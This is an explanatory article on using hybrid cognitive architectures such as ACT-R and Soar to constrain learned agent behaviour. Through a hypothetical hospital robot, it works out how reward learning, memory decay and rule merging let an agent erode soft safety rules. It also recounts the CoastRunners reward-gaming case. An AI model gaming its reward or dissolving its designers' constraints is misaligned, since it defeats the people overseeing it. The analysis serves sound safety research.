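# Hybrid Symbolic and Subsymbolic Cognitive Architectures as a Constraint on Learned Agent Behaviour

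## What a hybrid cognitive architecture is and why it is proposed for safety

A hybrid cognitive architecture is a software framework for building agents that act on explicit if-then rules and learn from experience by adjusting numbers attached to those rules and to the facts the rules use. Examples include ACT-R, Soar, CLARION and Sigma. Psychologists and computer scientists created the first of these frameworks to explain how people think, and later used them to build general-purpose artificial agents. More recently, a few researchers have proposed such designs as a safety measure. They reason that a designer who can read and edit an agent's rules can also use those rules to block certain actions, whatever the agent learns.

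### The parts of a hybrid agent

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories, processes and learning mechanisms on which developers can build many different agents. John Laird, who has long led the development of Soar, describes it in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) as task-independent infrastructure, which needs an agent's knowledge before it can solve any particular problem. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, illustrate the difference between an architecture and an agent with Rosie, an agent that runs on Soar and has a perceptual system, although Soar itself has no real perceptual system for physical sensors. The difference matters for safety because moving a safeguard from one agent's rules into the architecture extends it to every agent that runs on that architecture.

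A hypothetical hospital delivery robot illustrates the remaining terms. The robot carries medicines and samples between the pharmacy, the laboratory and the wards, and it learns from its own trips which routes are fast. The hospital has also given it a rule never to enter an isolation room, where staff keep a patient apart from others to stop an infection from spreading. The robot identifies these rooms by a sign on the door. Its camera takes an image of the door, and recognition software adds the label "isolation room" if it detects the sign.

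A production rule is an if-then rule that proposes or performs an action when its conditions match the agent's current state. For example, the robot might have the rule "if the robot is at the pharmacy and holds a delivery for ward B, then propose taking the east corridor."

Such rules belong to the agent's symbolic level, which consists of discrete, readable structures. The fact "room 12 is an isolation room" is also symbolic, and a nurse could check it against the building plan. The subsymbolic level consists of continuous quantities that change with experience. In the robot, one of these could be a number attached to the east-corridor rule that rises slightly after each fast trip. ACT-R has exact equations for such numbers. In other systems, the subsymbolic part is a neural network, which stores its knowledge in thousands or billions of connection weights.

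In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. If the robot earns more points for faster deliveries, it will choose the east corridor more often once that corridor has saved it time. The agent thereby learns a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions. The robot's policy might send it through the east corridor in the early morning and to the service lift during visiting hours.

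The two levels work together when the robot chooses a route for a delivery from the pharmacy to ward B. Its current state matches the conditions of several production rules, each for one possible route, and the numbers attached to the rules determine which route it takes. After the trip, the learning mechanism compares the reward with the chosen rule's number and raises or lowers that number. The text of the rules does not change, so a designer who opens the agent's files a month later will find the same list of routes with different numbers beside them. A neural network policy usually has no such list. Wray, Jones and Laird (2023) note in *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence* that when a decision process relies on a learned policy, the space of possible choices can remain implicit in the mapping from states to actions.

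The literature uses "hybrid" more loosely than this description suggests. Kotseruba and Tsotsos sort 84 architectures into symbolic, emergent and hybrid ones, where "emergent" covers designs that resemble neural networks. Symbolic designs are good at planning and reasoning but cope less well with perception and changing surroundings. Emergent designs adapt, but they are less transparent because their knowledge is spread across a network, and new learning may damage what they learned before. Hybrids try to combine the two approaches and form the largest group in the survey. Even the best-known systems have disputed labels. ACT-R's developers call it a hybrid but Soar's do not, and earlier surveys differ on whether each is symbolic or hybrid. Some developers class reinforcement learning as symbolic. Kotseruba and Tsotsos count everything other than explicit symbols and their manipulation as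 subsymbolic, including probabilities and reinforcement learning, which makes both ACT-R and Soar hybrids.

### From theories of the mind to general agents

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, set the field's research programme. In the early 1970s he complained that psychologists were testing one small hypothesis after another without the results adding up to a theory. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he called for a single set of mechanisms to account for problem solving, memory, learning, language, perception and movement, because one mind produces all of them. His candidate was Soar, which he had developed with Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar descended from some of the earliest AI programs and was purely symbolic for its first decades.

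John Anderson came to the same idea from experimental psychology. He began with a theory of human associative memory, published with Gordon Bower in 1973, and widened it into a theory called ACT that also covered rules and skills. He published *The Architecture of Cognition* in 1983, and the theory later developed into ACT-R, short for "adaptive control of thought–rational". Anderson wanted a model that would reproduce human performance, and people do not recall facts with equal ease or choose between strategies with perfect consistency. Numbers that change with experience were a natural way to capture this variation. Anderson and his colleague Christian Lebiere later worked with two other researchers to connect ACT-R with a neural network model. *SAL* (Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues, 2008), the paper on that work, describes ACT-R as a "hybrid symbolic-subsymbolic cognitive architecture".

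The Soar group also added non-symbolic elements in the system's ninth version and built in reinforcement learning. Rosenbloom meanwhile worked on a layer of probabilistic calculation beneath the rules, and his later architecture, Sigma, combines rules and probabilities in one mechanism.

By the 2010s the main systems had become similar enough for their developers to look for common ground. Jackson, in *Toward Human-Level Models of Minds*, traces the effort to a 2013 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, after which the work focused on ACT-R, Sigma and Soar. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom published the outcome in 2017 as *A Standard Model of the Mind*. In their model, a mind has a working memory for the current situation, a long-term memory for facts, another for procedures, and modules for perception and movement. The long-term memories hold symbolic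 structures together with numbers that influence how the system uses those structures. Developers of all three systems thus agreed on the hybrid design, though Soar and Sigma were never entirely separate, since Rosenbloom worked on both.

The organisers of a follow-up meeting wrote on their page, *2017 Symposium*, that they expected participants to dispute parts of the model, and that a gap in it often marked a lack of consensus rather than an unimportant topic. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, objected to what they saw as a glaring omission from the model and questioned whether convergence among architectures was good enough evidence for it. Researchers now mostly call the model the "Common Model of Cognition". Rosenbloom (2019), *Curriculum Vitae*, lists symposia titled "A Standard Model of the Mind" in 2017 and "A Common Model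 of Cognition" in 2018.

Safety played almost no part in this history. Kotseruba and Tsotsos say the field's ultimate goal is to model the human mind, which would bring human-level artificial intelligence closer. Robotics groups borrowed the designs for practical reasons. Kelley and Avery (2010), in *A cognitive robotics system*, for instance, based a robot controller loosely on ACT-R because they wanted more complex cognition on a robot. When Soar was nearly thirty years old, a visitor interested in AI risk attended the group's annual workshop and wrote about it on the online forum LessWrong. The report, *30th Soar workshop*, covers about two dozen talks on learning, memory, games and training software. The one safety concern it mentions among the researchers is how to make agents trustworthy and predictable enough for the military's rules of engagement.

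### Learned behaviour that nobody intended

The safety proposal is meant to address a long-known problem with reinforcement learning. A learner improves whatever its reward measures, which may differ from what its designers wanted.

In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described an agent they trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the way, not for progress round the course, and the researchers used the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course,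 but its average score was about 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

The learning algorithm found a policy with a high score, as it was supposed to. The error was in the choice of score. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) classes such failures as problems of specification, the task of making an agent do what its designers mean. The hospital robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an isolation room has doors on two corridors, and the shortest way to ward B is through it. If the reward depends only on delivery time, every trip through the room reinforces the robot's use of that route. Further learning will not correct the habit, because the reward does not include the infection risk.

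### The safety claim

The hypothesis behind the proposal is that if learning only adjusts numbers inside a structure of readable rules, the designer can limit what the agent may do, whatever it learns.

How much protection this offers depends on whether the limit is a soft or a hard constraint. A soft constraint lowers an action's value or probability, so enough learned value can outweigh it. Suppose the robot loses one point for every second a delivery takes, and the trip to ward B takes 150 seconds by the corridor and 90 seconds through the isolation room. If a rule subtracted 40 points for entering the room, the robot would lose 130 points by the shortcut and 150 by the corridor, so a robot that had learned both values would still take the shortcut. Subtracting 100 points would keep it in the corridor on an ordinary day, but if a closed lift stretched the corridor trip to 200 seconds,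 the robot would take the shortcut again because it would lose only 190. A hard constraint removes the action from the options whatever its learned value, so the robot never compares the two routes and the size of the numbers makes no difference. Wray and colleagues similarly distinguish choices that a constraint prohibits from choices that it only marks as undesirable.

Other conditions are less obvious. Learning must leave the rules alone, yet Soar and CLARION can learn new rules as well as adjust numbers. The designer also has to anticipate the danger, and probably no one would have written a rule against circling in a lagoon before the boat did it. Finally, the symbols have to be right. If a trolley hides the door sign, the robot's memory will contain no label for the room, the rule's conditions will not match, and the robot will drive in even though the rule is unchanged. Researchers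 call the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for symbol grounding, and every rule about the physical world depends on it.

Most of the people who make the claim come from robotics and cognitive science, and some make it more strongly than others. *Cognitive Silicon* (2025), a speculative blueprint for future computers, makes the strongest version. In its design, the outputs of statistical learning could not violate explicit rules "regardless of confidence". It also warns that this idea may be a "control illusion", because intelligence may not divide neatly into statistical and symbolic parts, and the layered design may impose a comfortable structure on something more integrated.

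Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2025) describe HARMONIC, a robot architecture with a layer of explicit knowledge for planning and a faster layer for movement, and contrast it with robots that run on large neural networks. They say that architectures of this type let people inspect decisions at every level, allow formal verification of safety constraints (mathematical proof that a system meets them) and accept new knowledge without retraining. In the movement layer, the controller handles collision avoidance before any command from the planner. Their evidence is two proof-of-concept systems, one for ship maintenance and one for search and retrieval, run in simulation and on physical robots. These demonstrations make the design credible as engineering, but a test of the safety claim would also need a learner whose reward favours breaking a rule.

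The robotics survey *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023) states that symbolic architectures suit formal verification and safety-aware planning. Wray and colleagues, who work on Soar, grant that today's systems obey the constraints their engineers build in "unfailingly but inflexibly", but they consider the inflexibility a defect. In their view, a general agent has to interpret vague rules, weigh conflicting ones and sometimes knowingly break one.

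Hybrid cognitive architectures are a very small area of AI safety research. Most current work on the safety of advanced AI concerns large neural networks, which have no production rules to inspect. Mineault and colleagues review eight proposals that draw on the study of the brain and mind, and only one of them is to build better cognitive architectures. They describe many of the eight as embryonic, with much of the literature in white papers and blog posts. Their safety argument for cognitive architectures resembles the one above, since they value separate modules that researchers can inspect and verify one at a time. But they do not recommend ACT-R or Soar. They write that most existing architectures cover a narrow set of psychological phenomena and took experts many years to build by hand. They would rather train large models on records of human behaviour and have those models write the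 readable part as probabilistic programs.

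## How ACT-R attaches learned numbers to symbolic rules

ACT-R keeps two kinds of learned numbers. Each production rule has a utility, which determines which of several matching rules fires. Each stored fact has an activation, which determines whether and how fast the agent can retrieve it from memory. Because ACT-R's developers have published equations for both, a designer can calculate when learning will override a safety rule. Whether it does depends mostly on where in the rules the designer puts the prohibition.

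### One cycle

ACT-R consists of modules that work in parallel. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a visual module that identifies objects, a manual module that moves the hands, a declarative module that stores facts and a goal module that keeps track of the current task. Each module exchanges information with the rest of the system through a buffer, a store that holds one chunk at a time. A chunk is a single fact made of named slots and values, such as "room: 12; type: isolation".

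Production rules can test only what is in the buffers. A fact in long-term memory therefore has no effect on behaviour until a rule requests it and the declarative module puts it in a buffer.

Suppose the hospital robot has brought medicine for a patient in room 12, which is an isolation room. It may wait outside until a nurse takes the package, but it must not drive in and leave the package by the bed. When it reaches the door, its goal buffer holds a chunk with the task and the room number. This chunk matches the conditions of a rule that sends the visual module a request to read the sign. The rule fires, and a moment later the visual buffer holds a chunk with the label "isolation room". (The label comes from the robot's recognition software, since ACT-R models what a person attends to, not how an image becomes a label.) The next cycle then begins. ACT-R compares the new buffer contents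 with the conditions of all its rules, selects one rule that matches and carries out its actions, which may change a buffer or send a request to a module.

Only one rule can fire per cycle, and each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds of simulated time. Gall and Frühwirth (2017), in *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, add that no other rule can match during this delay, although the modules keep working. If several rules match at once, ACT-R compares their utilities.

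### How a rule gains or loses utility

After a reward, ACT-R updates the utility U of a rule as follows:

U(new) = U(old) + a × (R − U(old))

Here R is the effective reward and a is the learning rate. *Utility Learning* (2020), a set of notes on the official ACT-R tutorial, gives a default learning rate of 0.2, so each reward moves the utility one fifth of the way from its old value to R. The effective reward is the reward minus the number of seconds between when the rule is selected and when the reward arrives. If the robot earns 20 points for a handover 6 seconds after a rule is selected, R for that rule is 14. Every rule that has fired since the previous reward is updated, and earlier rules have a lower R because more time has passed.

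Anderson and colleagues (2004) used a different formula for utility, PG − C, where P is the estimated probability that the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal and C is the expected cost, usually in time. Fu and Anderson (2004), in *Extending the Computational Abilities of the Procedural Learning Mechanism in ACT-R*, pointed out that this version required the modeller to define success in advance and let the agent learn only from success or failure. The agent could not learn, for example, that one treatment helps a patient somewhat and another helps a great deal. They proposed learning from the difference between the expected and the actual reward, where the reward can be any number. Their equation also used the utility of the next rule to fire, whereas the later standard version applies the reward directly to all recent rules. *Introduction to ACT R*, a set of teaching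 slides, lists both the old and the current formula and states that there is "no strong theory or evidence" for any particular one.

Utilities also vary at random from one cycle to the next. ACT-R adds noise to each and fires the matching rule with the highest total. The probability of choosing rule i is approximately

P(i) = exp(Uᵢ / (√2 × s)) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ / (√2 × s))

where s sets the size of the noise and the sum covers only the rules that match. Anderson and colleagues write the same equation with a single parameter t in place of √2 × s, and they set t to about 0.5 in their simulations. When the noise is small, the rule with the highest utility almost always fires. When it is large, the agent often tries the others, and this is how it discovers that a neglected rule pays better.

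The equations reproduce human choices fairly well. Fu and Anderson fitted their version to a 1964 experiment in which people guessed which of two lights would come on. When one light came on 90 per cent of the time, participants chose it in 66 per cent of the first twelve trials and 79 per cent of the fourth twelve, while the model chose it in 62 and 81 per cent. Choosing that light every time would have been the best strategy. ACT-R's noise was meant to capture such lapses, and it makes the model more psychologically realistic. In a robot, the same noise means that an action rated low but not ruled out will still occasionally happen.

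### When learning overtakes the safe rule

A designer could try to keep the robot out of room 12 with two competing rules. Both match when the robot is at the door with a package. The first rule's action is to wait outside, and the designer gives this rule a utility of 10. The second rule's action is to enter, and its utility starts at 0.

Suppose a nurse usually takes the package 10 seconds after the robot starts waiting. With 20 points for a handover, the effective reward for waiting is 10, so the utility of "wait outside" stays at the value the designer set. Entering takes only 6 seconds, so the effective reward for "enter" is 14. The reward again leaves out the infection risk.

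If the noise parameter s is 2, then √2 × s is about 2.83, and the gap of 10 points makes waiting about 34 times as likely as entering. At first, the robot therefore enters on about 2.8 per cent of its visits. Each time it enters, the utility of "enter" moves a fifth of the way towards 14.

| Rewarded firings of "enter" | Utility of "enter" | Chance of entering on the next visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 2.8% |
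| 1 | 2.8 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 14.8% |
| 3 | 6.8 | 24.6% |
| 4 | 8.3 | 35.1% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 44.8% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 52.9% |

After six rewarded entries, "enter" has a higher utility than the safe rule. This takes about 65 visits on average, or less than a week at ten deliveries a day, and more than half of those visits pass before the robot first enters. As the utility of "enter" approaches 14, the share of visits on which the robot enters rises towards 80 per cent, so a prohibition written as a competing rule is a soft constraint.

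Starting the safe rule at a higher number would help only briefly, because learning changes that number too. If the designer set "wait outside" to 100, each handover with an effective reward of 10 would lower it, to about 11 after 20 handovers.

Less noise is a better defence, but how well it works depends on the rewards. With Anderson and colleagues' value of 0.5 in place of 2.83, the robot would at first enter about once in 485 million visits. But if the ward is short of staff and a nurse takes 30 seconds to come, the effective reward for waiting drops to −10, and after four such waits the utility of "wait outside" is −1.8. The utility of "enter" is still 0, so the robot drives in even without noise.

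The designer could also attach a penalty to entering. According to *Utility Learning*, a reward goes only to the rules selected since the previous reward. If "enter" itself triggers a reward of −5, its utility settles near −5, because the later 20 points for the handover go to the rules that fire afterwards. When nurses come promptly, the utility of waiting stays at 10, and the robot enters on about 0.5 per cent of visits at the original noise level. On the understaffed ward, however, the utility of waiting settles at −10, and the robot would enter about 85 per cent of the time. The penalty also lowers the utility of harmless rules that fired just before "enter", such as the one that brought the robot to the door.

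Such details can matter as much as the size of a reward. *When, What, and How Much to Reward in Reinforcement Learning-Based Models* (2012) compares modellers' choices about rewards in learning models and reports that they lead to profoundly different behaviour. The timing of the reward has the strongest effect. The paper adds that the literature rarely discusses these choices, though every modeller must make them.

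### Putting the prohibition in the conditions

The designer can avoid this contest by adding a condition to "enter". The original rule is "if the robot is at the door with a package for this room, then drive in". The new version also requires that the robot has just read "ordinary room" on the sign.

According to the official tutorial in the *Architectures of Intelligence Course Guide* (2024), an ACT-R rule can apply only if all its conditions are true. Room 12 has an "isolation room" sign, so "enter" does not match and ACT-R never compares its utility with that of "wait outside". Gall and Frühwirth describe utilities as "dynamic, learned rule priorities", and these priorities apply only among rules that match. For utility learning, the condition is therefore a hard constraint.

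The wording of the condition also matters. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019) note in *ACT-R* that rules can test for the absence of an object in a buffer as well as its presence. A designer could therefore write "drive in unless there is an isolation label", but that rule would match whenever a trolley hid the sign. A rule that requires the label "ordinary room" keeps the robot outside in the same situation. It also keeps the robot out of every ordinary room with a missing or dirty sign, which causes delays and may lead staff to ask for the condition to be removed.

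Every rule that can move the robot through a door needs the condition. If the robot also has a general rule "follow the shortest route to the destination", that rule will take it through room 12 no matter how carefully the designer wrote "enter". Soar lets a rule prohibit an action, but ACT-R has no separate step in which one rule can veto an action another proposes, so an ACT-R designer has to find all the relevant rules and repeat the condition in each, or send all movement through a single rule that contains it.

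### How a correct rule gets the wrong fact

A condition can test only what is in a buffer, and the buffer's contents sometimes come from memory. A designer might have the robot retrieve the room's type from declarative memory to save time or because the sign is hard to read. Activation then determines which fact the robot retrieves.

Part of a chunk's activation depends on how often and how recently the agent has used it. ACT-R calls this part the base-level activation:

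B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Each t is the number of seconds since one use of the chunk, and the decay parameter d is normally 0.5. Every use adds to the sum, but its contribution shrinks over time. The equation comes from a study by Anderson and Lael Schooler of how the pattern of an item's past occurrences predicts whether someone will need it again. Activation therefore estimates how likely the agent is to need a fact, not whether the fact is true.

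The other part, spreading activation, depends on the current context:

A = B + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼ

The sum covers the items in the current goal, such as "room 12". W is the attention given to an item and S is the strength of its association with the chunk. According to the *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005), the values of W add up to 1 by default and are equal for all items. S is a constant, often about 2, minus the logarithm of the number of facts connected with the item. The more facts the robot has stored about room 12, the less a mention of the room helps it recall any one of them.

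Anderson and colleagues tested this account against a 1985 experiment in which participants learned sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" and practised recognising them for ten days. Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. Participants recognised a sentence more slowly when its person and place also appeared in other sentences, and practice made them faster without removing the difference. In ACT-R the time to retrieve a chunk is F × exp(−A), where F is a scaling constant, so more active chunks are retrieved faster. The recognition times predicted by this equation had a correlation of 0.986 with the measured times. This is good evidence for ACT-R as a theory of human memory, but a robot that runs on the same equations will also forget things, as people do.

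The agent can retrieve a chunk only if its activation, including some random noise, is above a threshold τ. The probability is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − τ) / s))

where s is now the noise in activation, a separate setting from the noise in utility. A chunk exactly at the threshold has a 50 per cent chance. *Run ACT-R Simulation*, an online version of the software, gives a default threshold of 0 and leaves the noise off unless the user sets it, with a recommended range of 0.2 to 0.8. Anderson and colleagues typically use 0.4, but they estimate the threshold afresh for each task.

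These settings could make the robot forget a safety warning quickly. Suppose a nurse tells it once that room 12 is now an isolation room, and it does not use the fact for an hour. The fact's base-level activation is then −½ × ln(3,600), or about −4.1. Context can add at most 2 if the constant in the association strength is 2. Even with that full boost, a threshold of 0 and noise of 0.4 give the robot about a 0.5 per cent chance of recalling the warning. If it has the rule "if memory contains no isolation warning for this room, drive in", failing to recall the warning could lead it to enter the room.

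Lowering the threshold could make the robot recall old facts reliably, but it would not stop the robot from recalling the wrong one. ACT-R stores a chunk in memory whenever a rule clears it from a buffer, and a new fact does not delete an older one that contradicts it. Suppose the robot has used the fact "room 12 is ordinary" once a day for 30 days, most recently yesterday, and a nurse now tells it "room 12 is an isolation room". When the robot tries to recall the type of room 12, both chunks match the request. Both are about room 12, so they get the same support from the context, and their base-level activations determine which one it recalls.

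At first the new fact is more active because it is recent. After about 16 minutes the old one overtakes it, because its 30 earlier uses together contribute more activation than a single use whose effect is decaying quickly. With noise of 0.4, the robot would retrieve "ordinary" about three times in four an hour after the nurse's warning. If it used neither fact for a day, the old fact's share would rise to about 98 per cent. Retrieving a chunk also raises its activation, as Ritter and colleagues note, so each mistake makes the next one more likely.

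In this case, a rule such as "if the retrieved type is 'ordinary', then drive in" would work as its author intended, because the chunk in the buffer gives the type as 'ordinary' even though the room is not. Someone who inspected only the rules would find nothing wrong.

ACT-R also has optional partial matching, which lets the declarative module return a chunk that is merely similar to the request. Modellers use it to reproduce human confusions. In the robot, it could return the type of room 13 when a rule requested the type of room 12. For a safety check, a designer can leave partial matching off and have the robot read the sign or query the hospital's current room list on each visit, so that the answer does not depend on activation.

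### When two rules become one

Utility learning leaves the text of the rules unchanged, but ACT-R can also write new rules through production compilation, which combines two rules that fired one after the other into a single rule with the effect of both. The idea goes back to Anderson's *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), which proposed that learners begin by interpreting facts about a task and later build those facts into their procedures.

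Anderson and colleagues illustrate the process with a memory test in which participants learn to answer "vanilla" with the number 7. At first the agent needs two rules, one that reads the word and requests its partner from memory, and another that types the number retrieved. Compilation combines these into a single rule that types 7 when the word is "vanilla", so the agent no longer retrieves the number from memory.

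The same process can produce a rule that skips a safety check. Suppose the robot has the rules "if at a door, retrieve the type of this room" and "if the retrieved type is 'ordinary', drive in". While room 12 is ordinary, the two fire in succession and produce the merged rule "if at the door of room 12, drive in". The merged rule does not check the room's type, so if room 12 later becomes an isolation room, the rule will still match at the door, even if the robot's memory by then contains only correct facts. The designer put the prohibition in the original rule's conditions, where utility learning could not override it, but the merged rule does not include it. If the robot recalls an outdated fact and compiles it into a rule, the retrieval error can become permanent in the same way.

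ACT-R prevents this when the check depends on perception. If one rule makes the visual module look at something and the next rule depends on the result, ACT-R does not merge them. Anderson and colleagues explain that the agent would otherwise be "hallucinating" the identity of a word it had not read. The robot's rules "read the sign" and "if the sign says 'ordinary room', drive in" therefore stay separate however often they fire. When two rules do merge, the first rule's conditions are also safe, because the merged rule can apply only where the first rule could.

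However, an agent can learn to act without searching the screen first. Anderson and colleagues modelled people learning a simulated naval radar task, which involved identifying aircraft and entering the results with function keys. Sixteen participants worked through twenty six-minute scenarios over two days, and their average rose from 12 identifications in the first scenario to 30 in the last. The model began with written instructions in its declarative memory. To save an entry, it first tried to retrieve the menu location of "save" from memory, failed, and then searched the screen. With practice it learned the locations, and production compilation turned the instructions into direct rules. By the end it pressed the key without the intermediate steps, and the time between the last two key presses had fallen from 1.74 to 0.30 seconds.

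This shortcut did no harm in the radar task because "save" was always on the same key at that point. But a room's type can change, and a robot with the rule "try to remember the room's type, and read the sign only if that fails" could go through the same stages. It would read the sign on early visits, rely on memory later and finally drive in without doing either. The ban on merging rules across a perceptual step would not prevent this, because by the time the rules merged there would be no perceptual step between them.

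A merged rule also needs repetition before it is selected regularly. In the 2004 version, its estimated probability of success starts at 0, and each time the same pair of rules fires and creates it again, the estimate moves 5 per cent of the way towards that of the first parent rule. It takes about 14 repetitions to get halfway. This slow increase gives some protection against a single retrieval error, but little against a fact that is true for a month and then changes. Once the merged rule starts being selected, it is usually chosen over its parents because it reaches the same goal in less time. The parent rules remain in memory and are sometimes selected because of noise, so the robot might check room 12 on one visit and drive straight in on the next.

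The designer can switch off production compilation and give up the gain in speed. If it stays on, the safety check should depend on a new reading of the sign at every visit, and no rule should let the robot use its memory instead. The designer can also look for merged rules, since ACT-R stores them in the same readable form as the others. But a merged rule such as "if at the door of room 12, drive in" looks harmless unless the reader knows that room 12 is now an isolation room.

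## How Soar, CLARION and Sigma combine rules with learned values

An ACT-R designer has to repeat a prohibition in every relevant rule. In Soar, a single rule can veto an action, and no learned value can override it. CLARION and Sigma can also make a rule binding, but only with particular settings.

### How Soar chooses an action

Soar chooses between operators, which are possible actions such as "enter room 12" or "wait outside". According to Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, every rule whose conditions match fires, and each adds one piece of knowledge about an operator. Some rules propose operators, some evaluate the proposals, and others carry out the operator that Soar selects. An evaluation is a preference, such as "waiting is better than entering" or "entering has a value of 14".

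When no more rules match, a fixed procedure works through the preferences. The Soar manual describes eight steps:

1. Require: if exactly one operator has a require preference and no rule prohibits it, Soar selects it immediately.
2. Acceptable: Soar lists all the operators that rules have proposed as acceptable.
3. Prohibit: Soar removes every operator with a prohibit preference.
4. Reject: Soar removes every operator with a reject preference.
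5. Better and worse: Soar removes every operator that is worse than another candidate.
6. Best: if any candidate has a best preference, Soar removes those that do not.
7. Worst: Soar removes candidates with a worst preference, unless all of them have one.
8. Indifferent: if the preferences treat the remaining candidates as interchangeable, Soar chooses among them, using their numeric preferences if they have any.

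If only one candidate remains after step 4, 5, 6 or 7, Soar selects it and skips the remaining steps. Reinforcement learning changes only the numeric preferences, which Soar doesn't use until step 8.

Suppose the robot is at the door of room 12 with a package and has learned the values that the ACT-R rules were approaching, 10 for waiting and 14 for entering. If no other preferences apply, both operators reach step 8. Soar's *decide* page lists several methods for this last choice. With the epsilon-greedy method, Soar usually takes the operator with the highest value but picks one at random with a default probability of 0.1, so the robot would enter on 95 per cent of visits. The Boltzmann method uses an exponential formula like ACT-R's. At its default temperature of 25, a gap of four points has little effect, and the robot would enter on 54 per cent of visits.

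Now the designer adds the rule "if an operator would take the robot into a room with an isolation sign, prohibit that operator". Soar removes "enter" at step 3. Waiting is then the only candidate, so Soar selects it after step 4 without using the numbers. It would still select waiting if the value of entering were 14,000.

This rule also covers other operators that lead into the room, such as "follow the shortest route", as long as each operator's description names the rooms on the way. It would not cover an operator described only as "go to ward B".

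### How strong each preference is

Soar also applies its other symbolic preferences before the learned values, but they are weaker than a prohibition. A reject preference removes an operator at step 4, but if another rule requires the same operator, Soar selects it at step 1 and never reaches the rejection. A designer who writes "waiting is better than entering" can rely on this only while waiting is a candidate. If the robot proposes waiting only when a nurse is nearby, Soar will select "enter" in an empty corridor because it is the only candidate. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules. It ranks the operators "fill", "empty" and "pour" with better and worse preferences, which is enough because no move in that task is dangerous.

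If one rule requires an operator and another prohibits it, Soar selects neither that operator nor any other. Suppose a programmer adds a require preference for "enter" because the hospital has decided that urgent medicine must reach the bedside. At an isolation room, this conflicts with the rule prohibiting entry and causes a constraint failure, which adding preferences cannot resolve. The robot stays outside, which is the safe outcome here. However, Soar then opens a substate, a separate workspace for solving the problem. Actions in the substate can resolve the conflict by removing one of the preferences, because a preference lasts only while the rule that created it still matches. If the prohibition depends on a stored fact that other rules can change, the agent's own problem solving could remove the prohibition.

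A prohibition can also lapse when the robot's view changes. Soar updates an operator's value only after selecting that operator, so a prohibited "enter" keeps the value it had before. If a trolley hides the sign, the prohibition disappears and the old value of 14 applies again immediately. With epsilon-greedy selection, the robot would enter on 95 per cent of such visits. As in ACT-R, a safer wording would prohibit entry unless the robot has just read "ordinary room".

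Soar still reacts if the sign comes into view late. It re-evaluates the preferences whenever they change and drops the current operator if it would now choose differently. But changes the operator has already made persist, so a separate rule is needed to cancel a drive command the robot has already sent. People with access to the software can also override a prohibition with the command "decide select", which forces Soar to choose a proposed operator regardless of preferences.

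### What reinforcement learning changes in Soar

Soar's *Reinforcement Learning*, the manual's chapter on this mechanism, identifies the rules that learning can adjust by their form. If a rule tests for a proposed operator, and its only action is to give that operator a constant numeric preference, learning will adjust the number. Several such rules can apply to one operator, and Soar adds their numbers to get the operator's value, Q. In one of the two main settings, called Sarsa, it then calculates

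δ = α × (r + γ × Q(next) − Q(current))

Here r is the reward and Q(next) is the value of the next operator Soar selects. The learning rate α is 0.3 by default, and the discount rate γ, which gives later rewards less weight, is 0.9. Soar divides δ equally among the rules that contributed to the current value. In the manual's example, two rules contribute 2.3 and −1 to an operator's value, for a total of 1.3. The reward is then 1.0 and the next operator's value is 0.5. δ is therefore 0.3 × (1.0 + 0.45 − 1.3) = 0.045, so each rule's value rises by 0.0225.

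Soar keeps learned values after a restart. In a Soar tutorial, an agent that can step left or right goes left less and less often over twenty runs as the value of going right increases.

Because Soar identifies these rules by their form, learning can weaken a penalty that a designer uses instead of a prohibition. The rule "if this is an isolation room, give 'enter' a value of −30" has the form that learning adjusts. Suppose another rule gives "enter" a starting value of 0, waiting has a steady value of 10, and each entry brings a reward of 14 and no later reward. After seven entries, the total value of "enter" has risen from −30 to about 10.4, which is higher than the value of waiting. The designer's penalty has shrunk to about −9.8, while the other rule's value has grown to about 20.2. With epsilon-greedy selection, the robot at first enters on 5 per cent of visits, so seven entries take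 about 140 visits, or two weeks at ten deliveries a day.

The designer could protect the penalty by giving the rule a second action, such as writing a line to a log, because learning would then no longer change the rule's number. But Soar compares the total value with the reward, so learning would compensate by raising the other rule's number to 44, which would bring the total close to 14.

Soar's default selection method, softmax, creates a further problem because it chooses uniformly at random if any operator's value is zero or negative. Otherwise, it favours operators with higher values. A penalty of −30 would thus make the robot enter on half its visits, more often than if entering had a small positive value. The manual advises users to switch to epsilon-greedy or Boltzmann selection when they turn on reinforcement learning. Soar stopped making this switch automatically in version 9.3.2.

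A lasting penalty has to come through the reward. Rules copy rewards from the agent's input into the part of working memory where Soar reads them, so the designer can add a rule that supplies a negative reward whenever the robot enters an isolation room. The penalty is still a soft constraint, and the reward rules can contain mistakes. Soar does not check whether it has already counted a reward, so if the 20 points for a handover stay in working memory for three cycles, it will count them three times.

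The values can also come from a deep neural network trained outside Soar, which is much more flexible than Soar's linear sum of the numbers attached to matching rules. A designer could pass the network's value estimates to Soar as input and write a rule that copies each estimate into a numeric preference. Soar's own learning would not adjust this rule, because the rule's number is a variable, not a constant. The estimates would enter at step 8, and a prohibition at step 3 would still override them, as long as the network could not send motor commands by another route.

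### How chunking writes new rules

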